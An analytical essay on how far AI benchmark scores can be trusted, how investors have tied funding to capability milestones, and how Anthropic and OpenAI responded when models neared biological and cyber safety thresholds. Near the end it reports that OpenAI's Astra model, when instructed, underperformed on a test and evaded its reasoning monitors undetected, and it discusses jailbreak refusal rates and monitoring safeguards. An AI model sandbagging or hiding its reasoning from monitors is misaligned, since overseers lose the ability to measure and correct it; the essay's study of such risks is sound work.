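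These percentages are approximate, since reviewers who checked the same papers agreed only moderately, and the sample ends in 2024. But the weaknesses are serious for anyone who wants to attach money or legal duties to a score. One of the review's examples is AIME, a school mathematics competition that forbids calculators and so uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A high score is therefore weak evidence of how well a model handles larger numbers. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Fernandez-Llorca, 2025) covers about 100 studies of benchmark problems and finds many of the same faults, along with commercial pressures that favour record scores.

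A loosely worded milestone can also be met in name only, even when no test is involved. *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, published in 1984, was credited to a computer program called Racter. The book collected whimsical fragments, and its main attraction was that a computer had written it. An investor who had promised to pay when a computer wrote a published book would have owed the money.

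Whether a flaw helps the developer depends on what the score triggers:

| What goes wrong | Effect on the score | If the score releases money | If the score brings duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers leak into the training data | Too high | The investor pays too early | Safeguards start too early |
| Tests reject correct answers | Too low | The developer misses a payment it earned | Safeguards start too late |
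| The developer publishes only its best result | Too high | The investor pays too early | The developer has no reason to do this |
| The developer publishes only its weakest result | Too low | The developer has no reason to do this | Safeguards start too late |

A regulator can partly allow for low scores with a larger safety buffer, but only if it has some idea how low they are.

### A target met on paper

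Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official US emissions tests for years. In September 2015, the Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software that detected the test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during testing. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen had met the target without serving the tests' purpose, which was to keep the air clean.

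Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the discrepancy by driving the cars with portable measuring equipment. The comparison with AI fails here because nitrogen oxides are themselves the harm that the rule limits, and they can be measured on any road. No instrument measures how well a model could coach a novice through making a weapon, so testers must rely on a substitute even outside the laboratory. Volkswagen also wrote its software to cheat, whereas a benchmark can leak or break by accident.

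### Private and renewed tests

Keeping the questions secret is the most direct protection against leaks, but it also prevents most outsiders from finding errors. FrontierMath shows that secret questions can still be wrong. Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024 and released its major correction about a year and a half later.

A milestone that relies on secret test answers also depends on who holds them. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems, owns them and has access to the solutions for all but 50. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know about these terms. This doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the answers. But if an investor were paying OpenAI for a FrontierMath score, only the 50 problems with withheld solutions would offer much protection against gaming.

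A hidden test can also become predictable. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) classifies Chatbot Arena as a private evaluator because it hides part of its process. The paper warns that models can adapt too closely to the formats and subjects Chatbot Arena's users prefer.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied how well 60 benchmarks could still distinguish the best models. They compared the spread among the top five scores with the uncertainty expected from the number of questions. On 29 benchmarks, the top scores were so close that they had lost much of their ability to distinguish the models. Private benchmarks did no better than public ones, but the sample included only four private ones and the study didn't measure cheating, so it is weak evidence against keeping benchmarks private.

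Akhtar and colleagues recommend larger tests, regular new questions and a plan for retiring a benchmark before it stops being useful. New questions limit the damage from a leak, but they can differ in difficulty from the old ones. A model that scores 80% this year might score 65% on next year's set without being any worse. A contract that renews its test should therefore require the tester to run the same older model on both sets and adjust the pass mark. The larger burden is expert time. OpenAI calls privately written tests with trained reviewers "resource-intensive", though it considers them increasingly necessary.

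### Several measures at once

A model trained to pass one test may fail another. The model that doubled its win rate on ArenaHard improved little elsewhere, so a second, unrelated test would have shown that the gain was narrow.

How to combine the results depends on whether a false pass or a false fail is worse. Suppose four independent tests each give the wrong answer 10% of the time. If an investor pays only when a model passes all four, a model without the capability has a one in 10,000 chance of getting the money. A model with the capability passes all four only 66% of the time (0.9^4), so the developer misses a payment it has earned in about a third of cases.

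A safety rule should usually require action if a model passes any of the four tests. It would almost never miss a dangerous capability, but it would raise a false alarm for 34% of harmless models. A developer might reasonably object to paying for that many unnecessary safeguards. The regulator could reduce the cost by requiring only more testing after one pass and safeguards after two.

This arithmetic assumes that the tests fail for different reasons. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro both took their tasks from the histories of software projects, and both graded some solutions on details that the tasks didn't state. Using the two together would therefore have given much less protection than calculated.

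### Real-world trials

Memorising the answers is harder when nobody has done the work before. An investor could give a model a random sample of new faults from a customer's software and have the customer's engineers judge the fixes. The contract would still need careful wording, because if it counted every accepted change, a developer could collect most of the money by correcting spelling mistakes in the documentation. Profit is harder to fake, but a profit target such as the $100 billion once attached to artificial general intelligence depends on prices and competitors as well as on what the system can do.

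Trials are slow and expensive, and the result may still be unclear. Anthropic added stronger safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite work that included what Karnofsky calls a well-resourced randomised controlled trial. A regulator that waits for a decisive trial may wait through several generations of models. For dangerous capabilities, a trial is more useful for deciding whether to relax safeguards than whether to start them.

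### Audits of the test itself

An auditor who checks the test as well as the model can catch broken questions before anyone relies on the score. This can take a lot of work. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, an automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, and five engineers then reviewed each one, for a total of 1,430 reviews. The engineers judged 249 of the tasks broken, while AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the same tasks broken.

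AI assistance may make audits much cheaper, and Epoch AI's experience with FrontierMath suggests it can find errors that human reviewers miss. But the errors an audit finds also depend on which tasks it checks. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified began with tasks that its model often failed, which is a good way to find tests that reject correct answers but a poor way to find tests that accept wrong ones. A developer hoping for a payment has a financial incentive to report the first kind of error and ignore the second. The auditor should therefore examine a random sample of passes as well as failures, and shouldn't rely on the developer to do this.

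### Who chooses the test

Singh and colleagues propose rules that would make selecting results much harder. A leaderboard would permanently publish every score, including those of private versions, and announce a limit on private testing, such as three versions at a time. A contract or law could adopt similar rules, with a third party choosing the questions after the developer has fixed the version to be tested. The investor should also check that the tested version is the one it will receive, because Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that a model on the Arena matched the one available to the public.

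Rules that require developers to publish every poor result may lead honest developers to test less often. Private testing helps them find faults before release, so for a safety trigger, the harm from less testing would outweigh the benefit of publication. A better rule would let developers run as many practice tests as they like, provided that the regulator can see all the results and a separate final test determines whether the trigger has fired.

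Naming the test in advance prevents either side from choosing a convenient one later, but tests now stop being useful quickly. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro in February 2026 and withdrew the recommendation in July. A five-year investment agreement that named it would have needed a new test within months, when each side already knew which replacement would suit it. The agreement should therefore specify who chooses the next test and what happens to the payment in the meantime.

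## How has funding been tied to capability milestones?

An investor who pays in tranches has to choose a test and replace it when it is no longer informative. In return, the investor can save money by stopping payments if the project fails.

### What staged payment is worth

Suppose a developer needs $10 million to build a prototype and another $40 million to turn it into a product. The prototype has a 30% chance of reaching an agreed milestone. If it does, the product will be worth $150 million to the investor, and if it doesn't, the product will be worth nothing. An investor who pays everything at the start can expect, in millions of dollars,

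0.3 × 150 − 50 = −5

An investor who pays the $40 million only after the milestone can expect

−10 + 0.3 × (150 − 40) = 23

Paying in stages turns a bad investment into a good one, even though the technology is no more likely to work. The entire $28 million difference comes from the 70% of cases in which the prototype fails and the investor never makes the second payment.

That calculation assumes a perfect test. If the test wrongly passes a fifth of the failures, the investor wastes $40 million in 14% of cases (0.7 × 0.2). The average loss is $5.6 million, which reduces the value to $17.4 million. It would therefore be worth paying up to $5.6 million to eliminate those errors, more than half the cost of the prototype.

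The investor would lose money on average only if the test passed more than about 82% of failures. Staging looks very robust on these numbers, but Goodhart's law suggests the error rate will rise once $40 million depends on the result.

A test can also be too strict. If it wrongly fails a fifth of the prototypes that work, the investor misses a gain of $110 million in 6% of cases, and the value falls to $16.4 million. In this example, a test that is too strict costs slightly more than one that is too lenient, but an investor with a large possible payoff should worry about both errors.

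The investor and developer also have to agree on how large a stake the second tranche buys. If they fix the share price at the start and reaching the milestone makes the company more valuable, the investor gets the new shares for less than they are worth. The developer may have to hire staff and reserve chips before knowing whether the money will arrive.

### Microsoft, OpenAI and the meaning of AGI

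Under the best-known capability condition in AI finance, reaching the milestone would have taken rights away from the investor. In 2019, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and provided computing in exchange for access to its technology, according to The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*. OpenAI announced that it would license only some of its "pre-AGI technologies". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the condition from that announcement to its apparent end seven years later.

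OpenAI's Charter, first published in 2018, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This describes a goal reasonably well but is too vague for a contract. "Most" could refer to occupations, tasks or wages. It's also unclear whether physical work counts, or whether a system outperforms a person if it does the job better but costs ten times as much. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare success early based on one impressive model.

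In December 2024, The Information reported that an undisclosed 2023 agreement defined AGI by profit. According to the report, which Willison quotes, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion.

The $100 billion figure came from the limit on investors' returns, not from a measure of how well a system could do human work. It made the condition closer to a repayment clause, since Microsoft would keep its rights until OpenAI had a system that could earn the investors everything they were due. The condition was also open to dispute, because a system's "ability" to generate $100 billion is a forecast and the reported wording gives no period for earning it.

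In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). Previously, the decision had been OpenAI's alone. Under the new terms, OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods would last until the panel confirmed AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would run through 2032, even if OpenAI reached AGI sooner.

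The fixed dates probably did as much as the panel to make the agreement workable, because they reduced what either company could gain from a dispute over the definition. But the revenue share had no fixed date. The public terms didn't cover who would choose the experts, what evidence they would see or how sure they would have to be. The panel could only respond to a declaration, so OpenAI still controlled when a review would happen.

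The same agreement set compute thresholds, or limits on computing power, that would apply to Microsoft's models if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before OpenAI had declared it. OpenAI gave no number but described the limits as significantly larger than the systems used to train the leading models of the time.

The capability condition on payments lasted only six more months. Under the terms in OpenAI's *NEXT PHASE OF MICROSOFT PARTNERSHIP*, from 27 April 2026, payments to Microsoft through 2030 stay at the same percentage, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* reports that the percentage is 20% and that the companies did not disclose the cap. Willison and The Verge both interpreted the new wording to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies.

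| Version | What it fixed | What the public terms or reports left open |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 deal and Charter definition | Microsoft's licence covered only technology from before AGI | How to measure "most economically valuable work" |
| Profit test, reported in 2024 | A figure of about $100 billion | How to show that a system could earn it, and over what period |
| October 2025 | A panel had to confirm AGI, and some rights had end dates | Who would sit on the panel and what standard of proof it would use |
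| April 2026 | Payments run through 2030 whatever the technology can do, up to a cap | The size of the cap, and whether the definition of AGI still has any use |

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra just over four months after the April terms. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Brockman said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

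Under the October 2025 terms, the revenue share would have ended if OpenAI had formally declared AGI and the panel had confirmed it. At 20%, this would have saved OpenAI $2 billion for every $10 billion of revenue. Microsoft could have argued that AGI had not been reached by citing Epoch AI's trials on real work, in which none of six recent models met the standard for an employee, while OpenAI could have cited Astra's discoveries of unknown software flaws as evidence that it had. The Charter's definition of AGI gives no way to weigh these results against each other, so the companies were probably wise to drop the condition before anyone had to apply it.

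### Amazon's $35 billion

Amazon's 2026 deal with OpenAI looked much more like the staged payment in the example. Amazon announced on 27 February that it would invest $15 billion first and another $35 billion "when certain conditions are met". The conditional $35 billion was 29% of the $122 billion OpenAI eventually raised in that round.

Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, states that the company would have to pay if OpenAI listed its shares on a US stock market or met "specified milestones". Under the contract, Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), if a "Mandatory Funding Event" occurred before a listing, OpenAI had two business days to notify Amazon, which then had five business days to buy all the remaining shares. Amazon blacked out the definition of that event in the public copy.

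Amazon's obligation under the letter would lapse at the end of 2028, or earlier if a separate product collaboration agreement ended. Certain "specified events", also redacted, could delay the purchase. No outside verifier appears in the public text, though one might be named in the redacted passages. Either company could sue in Delaware if the other refused to perform its obligations.

Amazon could buy any or all of the remaining shares at any time, without waiting for a trigger, at the price it paid for its first $15 billion, which works out to about $688 a share. It therefore held an option as well as an obligation. Amazon could buy at the old price if OpenAI's value rose, and hold off if it fell, unless a trigger forced it to buy.

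The filings don't show that the hidden milestone was AGI. That idea comes from The Information, which reported while the terms were still being negotiated that the $35 billion could depend on OpenAI going public or reaching AGI. It cited three people who had communicated with OpenAI's executives. Reuters said in a story carried by The Standard that it could not immediately verify the report. In April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) described the condition as a "technological milestone", which could mean AGI but could also mean a benchmark score or a new product.

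Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." GeekWire took this as a sign that the Amazon deal had no AGI clause. But Altman was talking about deals that end at AGI, as Microsoft's rights once did, so his statement is consistent with a payment that begins at AGI.

Amazon has since paid the full conditional amount. PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*, citing a 31 July filing, reports that Amazon invested $13.7 billion in the second quarter and the other $21.3 billion after 30 June. OpenAI had not gone public, and Amazon did not explain why it paid.

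Amazon almost certainly made at least the first of those payments by choice, because a mandatory event would have required it to buy all the remaining shares at once, except where the law allowed it to buy only some. *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic* (张), a Chinese-language summary of a Financial Times story, reports that neither trigger had been met when Amazon finished paying. According to people familiar with the matter, Amazon agreed to invest the full amount only after OpenAI renegotiated its contract with Microsoft in April, which allowed Amazon to supply cloud computing to OpenAI.

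If that account is right, a commercial obstacle mattered more to Amazon than the milestone in its contract. In that case, the deal does not show whether a capability test can control the release of $35 billion. It does show how easily an investor can give up the protection of staged funding when it wants the shares or the business that comes with them.

### Paying as data centres are built

An investor can tie payments to the computing capacity a developer installs, which avoids disputes about what a model can do. In September 2025, Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, announced that it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages, as OpenAI deployed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. That is an average of up to $10 billion per gigawatt. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear power station.

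The plan stalled in negotiations, according to a Reuters report cited by Particle News. In February 2026, Nvidia agreed to invest $30 billion in OpenAI, though it was unclear whether this replaced the earlier plan. IFR (2026) reports that the investment came with a commitment from OpenAI to buy more of Nvidia's chips. According to The Standard, Nvidia and SoftBank each planned to pay their $30 billion in three instalments over the year, which suggests that the payments were tied to dates.

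In October 2025, AMD, Nvidia's main rival in these chips, gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for almost nothing. OpenAI could buy them in portions as its deployment of AMD chips grew from one gigawatt to six. AMD's share price also had to reach set levels, so OpenAI would gain most if the chips were a commercial success.

Capacity is much easier to verify than AGI, since an investor can count the chips and read the electricity meter. But it mostly measures spending. A chip supplier may intend its payment to encourage that spending, while a purely financial investor gets less from a capacity milestone. Staging was valuable in the worked example because the milestone revealed whether the product would succeed. When a data centre opens on time, the investor learns that the developer can find land, power and builders, but remains almost as unsure about the product as before.

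SoftBank set an even simpler condition for its 2025 investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, one that required no expert panel to verify. It could cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI did not complete its corporate restructuring by the end of the year. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October, and SoftBank paid in full in December.

### Fixed payments, prizes and purchase promises

Governments have more experience than AI investors with paying for technical results. One of the best-tested cases is NASA's Commercial Orbital Transportation Services programme, which began in 2006 and paid companies to develop spacecraft to carry cargo to the International Space Station. NASA agreed a fixed payment for each milestone and paid nothing extra if the work cost more than expected.

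The milestones included design reviews, engine tests and flights, and some required companies to raise private money. Rocketplane Kistler, one of the first two companies NASA chose, couldn't raise enough. NASA ended the agreement in October 2007 after paying about $32 million of a possible $207 million, and offered the remaining money to new bidders. The other company, SpaceX, reached the International Space Station in May 2012 after receiving $396 million. SpaceX had spent about $300 million developing its Falcon 9 rocket. NASA later used its cost model to estimate that developing the rocket would have cost about $4 billion under the agency's traditional methods, or $1.7 billion under a more commercial approach.

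That is strong evidence for milestone payments, but the conditions were favourable. Engineers had known for decades how to put cargo into orbit, and it was easy to verify whether a capsule had reached the station. NASA also wanted to buy the service afterwards, and in 2008 it awarded SpaceX $1.6 billion of cargo flights. The fixed payments were better at limiting NASA's costs than at keeping the work on time. SpaceX's first test flight of the capsule came about two years late.

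A prize pays only for the final result. In 2004, DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered $1 million to the team whose driverless vehicle was fastest to complete a desert course of about 140 miles. The best vehicle travelled just over seven miles, so DARPA kept the money. It doubled the prize the next year, and five vehicles completed a 132-mile course. But the teams had to pay for most of the work themselves, which a small company can afford for a vehicle but not for a frontier AI model.

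DARPA later reduced that burden in its AI Cyber Challenge, a competition for systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. It gave seven small companies up to $1 million each to help them take part. For the August 2025 final, DARPA planted 70 flaws in real open-source software, so the answers could not have leaked into a model's training data. The teams' systems found 54 of them and repaired 43, and also found 18 flaws that DARPA had not planted. The top three teams won a total of $8.5 million.

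In an advance market commitment, a funder promises to buy a product that doesn't exist yet or that nobody makes enough of. Five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion in this way for pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. From 2010, manufacturers received an extra payment on early doses and agreed to supply later ones at no more than $3.50 each. More than 150 million children had received the vaccine by 2020.

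Some of this would probably have happened anyway. Michael Kremer, one of the economists behind the idea, acknowledged with two colleagues in 2020 that suitable vaccines were already in late development when the scheme began. The scheme therefore tested whether a purchase promise could expand production, and provides much weaker evidence about whether such a promise can bring about a distant invention. A funder that wants something further off also has to describe the product before anyone knows what form it will take.

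In November 2025, the UK government announced that it would commit up to £100 million to act as the first customer for British start-ups whose AI chips meet a set performance standard. Chips suit this approach because a buyer can measure their speed and energy use directly. A commitment to buy an AI model would be harder to write, since a rival might offer a better model for less before the start-up had finished its own.

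### Research without clean milestones

Much research doesn't produce a result halfway through that predicts how it will end. If the milestone carries no information, staging can be worse than useless. Suppose the test in the example is no better than a coin toss, so that the investor pays for the second stage of half the projects at random. The expected value is

−10 + 0.5 × (0.3 × 150 − 40) = −7.5

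The investor loses more than it would by paying everything at once, because it pays for prototypes and then abandons half the projects that would have succeeded.

Biomedical research provides some evidence that patient funding can produce better results than tightly controlled funding. The economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared researchers funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which tolerates early failure and gives people long terms and wide freedom, with similarly accomplished researchers on government grants, which had shorter terms and more closely defined projects. The Institute's researchers published highly cited work at a much higher rate, but also published more papers that attracted little attention. The comparison wasn't randomised, and the Institute is very good at choosing people, so the funding rules may explain only part of the difference.

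A narrow target can also distort work that does have milestones. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that if an employer can measure only some parts of a job, strong rewards for those parts draw effort away from the rest. If $35 billion depended on a coding score, a developer would have good reason to move its best researchers to coding, even if it expected other work to matter more in five years.

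This could be especially harmful for safety research. Many tests measure whether a model can write software, but as Cotra pointed out, researchers have no settled way to measure whether it would try to undermine human control. If investors pay for what they can measure, milestone funding will favour more capable models over better-understood ones. An investor could add a safety condition to each tranche, such as an outside review of the developer's safeguards, though paperwork alone is more likely to satisfy a review than a practical test such as a flight to a space station.

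Staged funding therefore suits the expensive later part of a project better than the research that comes before it. A funder could support a small team for several years without technical targets, then attach milestones when the team asks for much more money to build a large system. By then, both would know more about what the system was supposed to do, and a wrong decision would cost enough to justify a proper test.

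## What have AI companies done when a model reached a threshold?

AI companies have had to act on safety thresholds without a decisive test like those a funder can insist on before paying. In the three best-documented cases, a company added safeguards because it could not rule out that its model had a dangerous capability. The third case, OpenAI's Astra, is the only one in which the company later concluded that the model had the capability.

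### Anthropic's biological safeguards

Until May 2025, Anthropic released all its models under a baseline set of protections called AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2). Its policy required a stricter set, ASL-3, for any model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that ASL-3 was also required if Anthropic had not yet established that a model was far enough below this threshold. The company therefore couldn't avoid the stricter protections by leaving a model's capabilities uncertain.

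Anthropic began work on its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards before any model needed them. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was below the threshold but had improved on tests related to biological weapons, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). After that release, Anthropic decided to apply the ASL-3 safeguards to its next top model even if it had not established that the model needed them. It wanted to be ready early and expected to have to correct the first version.

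Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a trial that Anthropic ran before releasing its next top model, Claude Opus 4. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while another could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The online primer *Claude 4* reports that the control group scored 25% and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%, a ratio of 2.53. Anthropic's limit for acceptable risk was 2.8, and it decided that 2.53 was too close to that limit to rule out the need for ASL-3. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4 had a ratio of 1.70.

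"Cannot rule out" was a fair description of the evidence. Both Opus 4 scores had a margin of 13 percentage points, so the ratio could have been anywhere from 1.3 to 6.3, and the trial could not show whether it was above or below 2.8. Some outside testers also reported to Anthropic that Opus 4 was qualitatively different from any model they had tested before.

The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that read each request and answer and block a narrow range of help with biological weapons. Anthropic also paid people who found general-purpose ways around the classifiers, and let vetted organisations apply for exemptions. To protect the model's weights from theft, it required two people to approve access to them and limited how fast data could leave its systems. Because the weights are so large, a thief would need a long time to copy them out under that limit, giving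 security staff a better chance of noticing. Anthropic still considered itself vulnerable to state-backed attackers, according to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*.

All this was provisional. Anthropic said it might return Opus 4 to the old protections if further tests cleared it.

### What the laboratory trial found

Much better evidence came about nine months later. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 153 novices had eight weeks in a real laboratory to attempt five harmless tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Opus 4, with the safety classifiers off. The staff who scored the results did not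 know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). But people with AI got further on most individual steps, and 69% of them succeeded in growing human cells, compared with 55% of the others. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

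The result is reassuring about the models of mid-2025, but less so than the headline figures suggest. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Many participants also used the models poorly, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work to ask what had gone wrong. The top of the interval, 2.62, isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's limit of 2.8, because the limit was for written plans and the trial measured laboratory work. That difference matters because *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that on computer-based tasks, novices with AI outperformed novices with the internet and even experts.

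The trial was also too slow to guide decisions about Opus 4. It cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to set up and run, according to METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), written by one of the organisers. Companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four new frontier models came out during the trial. The organiser recommends running such trials about twice a year to check the faster tests, and building safeguards before a trial shows they are needed.

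Six days after Hong and colleagues published, Anthropic wrote that it had supported an extensive laboratory trial, probably theirs, and that the results were ambiguous. It kept the safeguards. It also judged that the policy had led it to develop better safeguards without an unreasonable burden on the company, but had done much less to persuade other companies and governments that the risk was real. Anthropic blamed this failure partly on its own uncertainty about whether its model was dangerous, which made it harder to convince others to act.

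Anthropic is judging its own policy here, but the sequence of events supports what it says about safeguards. No law required them and no attack had prompted them. Anthropic was preparing them months before it had the test results for Opus 4, so the threshold served mainly as a deadline.

### OpenAI's High rating for biology

On 18 June 2025, OpenAI warned in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it expected upcoming models to reach its High threshold for helping novices make biological weapons, so it would need adequate safeguards before it could release them. In Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), an OpenAI official said of the safeguards, "We basically need, like, near perfection."

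OpenAI trained its models to give the public general explanations of sensitive biology without step-by-step instructions or help with failed experiments. It added monitors that blocked risky answers, banned some users and hired teams to attack the whole system. Few people were good at both biology and tricking models, so OpenAI paired experts in each. It had already put early versions of these safeguards on o3, a model below the threshold, and used the experience to fix problems in its procedures for human review.

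In July, OpenAI gave its first High rating to ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and carry out tasks. It did so as a precaution and acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

Fourteen months later, the rating was still a precaution. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the results of four written tests of laboratory knowledge. Because OpenAI trains its models to refuse some of the questions, it also calculates a cautious score that treats every refusal as a correct answer:

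| Test | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct | Level that suggests High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing virology experiments | 56% | 63% | 31% |
| Fixing published laboratory procedures | 41% | 45% | 54% |
| Hands-on knowledge | 63% | 90% | 80% |
| Fixing unpublished laboratory procedures | 48% | 63% | 36% |

Astra exceeded the level on three of the four tests, but on the test of hands-on knowledge it did so only because of the refusals. OpenAI is considering retiring that test and the one on unpublished procedures, because models may now be too good at them for the results to be informative. That would leave two tests, with Astra above the level on one and below it on the other. OpenAI says laboratory studies might eventually change its conclusion.

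A "cannot rule out" rating is therefore easy to apply but hard to remove. Newer models keep scoring well on the quick tests, so those tests cannot show that the models are below the threshold, and the laboratory studies that might do so were done on older models. This is tolerable if the safeguards do little to restrict legitimate use. OpenAI reports that Astra answers about 98% of harmless biology questions in its tests, slightly fewer than the previous model, and the company gives vetted organisations fuller access.

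Besides the threshold, Anthropic's example may also have influenced OpenAI's decision. Anthropic had acted a month before the June warning, which made it easier for OpenAI to do the same and harder to explain doing nothing. But OpenAI had been building its safeguards around a published threshold for some time, and o3 had early versions of them before Anthropic activated ASL-3. Anthropic's example is more likely to have affected the timing than the decision itself.

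### Astra: from "cannot rule out" to Critical

The Astra case moved much faster. Tests in the first days of August 2026 showed that OpenAI's unreleased Astra model was far better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High. On the evening of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and announced this the next day. The evidence published by then was a description of a few days of internal tests and some expert judgement.

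News reports differ on what the framework required. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI had to slow development until it had the right safeguards, while Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes a commitment to pause. The framework's 2025 text was stricter than either account. It called for OpenAI to halt further development until it had written a standard for Critical safeguards.

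OpenAI paused only the Astra work that did not yet meet its new, stricter security controls, which included isolated test environments, limited network access and encryption of the model's weights. This is a defensible reading of the rule, because OpenAI was writing the missing standard and had not confirmed that Astra was Critical. But OpenAI was deciding what counted as safe enough while deciding which work could continue, so outsiders had no earlier standard to compare the controls with.

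OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, described much wider measures. For two weeks, the company had stopped training its latest models intended for release with reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run and a significant amount of other Astra work were still on hold, but smaller-scale training continued.

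OpenAI also began to monitor all of Astra's use of software tools. Automated systems check the model's internal activity, reasoning and actions. If they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. A company under commercial pressure would be tempted to save some of that computing by monitoring less, unless it were required to keep the monitoring in place.

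OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August and confirmed on 1 September that Astra was Critical. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold at that point.

### Was the Critical rating right?

The strongest evidence came from tests in which OpenAI's security experts gave Astra a goal, source code and standard tools, then supervised it without offering ideas. Astra broke into a widely used browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra also defeated the protections of an operating system within 12 hours.

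OpenAI had reason to give less weight to Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, because on one task Astra could not exploit the flaw it was given and passed by using a different, publicly known flaw from memory. On an internal test built from flaws that were nearly all unknown to the public, Astra succeeded on 10 of 22 targets, while GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 1.

Results from Irregular, an outside evaluator, were less clear. In its tests, Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol but did not succeed against any fully hardened target, and the Critical threshold is specifically about hardened targets. One likely reason Irregular's results differed from OpenAI's is effort, since OpenAI ran Astra at its highest setting with up to 64 helper agents. But one browser and one operating system do not clearly count as the "many" systems that the first route to Critical requires, even if very many people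 use them.

OpenAI could have used Irregular's report to justify keeping the High rating, but it chose the stricter one, which the UK AI Security Institute's tests later supported. Karnofsky had described pressure at Anthropic to do the opposite. However, OpenAI had already done most of its pausing by 1 September, so confirming the stricter rating caused relatively little further disruption.

### The release and its cost to defenders

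OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first announcement. The company judged that the new safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk that criminals would use the model and the risk that it would attack systems on its own. In one set of tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Additional filters catch some of the attempts that Astra doesn't refuse.

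OpenAI relies partly on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but this safeguard is weaker with Astra, which is better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes there. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test and evade the monitors, it could do so undetected. OpenAI saw this only when it gave those instructions, but a model that could hide its abilities without being told to would undermine capability thresholds as well as monitoring.

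The restrictions also affect people who protect computer systems. A defender often needs to build a working attack to learn whether a flaw is serious enough to fix first. In OpenAI's tests, the standard version of Astra completed 2.4% of requests for such attacks, while Daybreak Blue, the version for approved defenders, completed 92%. For simulated attacks on a client's own systems, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%. OpenAI at first let only a small group of testers use Astra for advanced security work, and planned to widen access later through Daybreak Blue.

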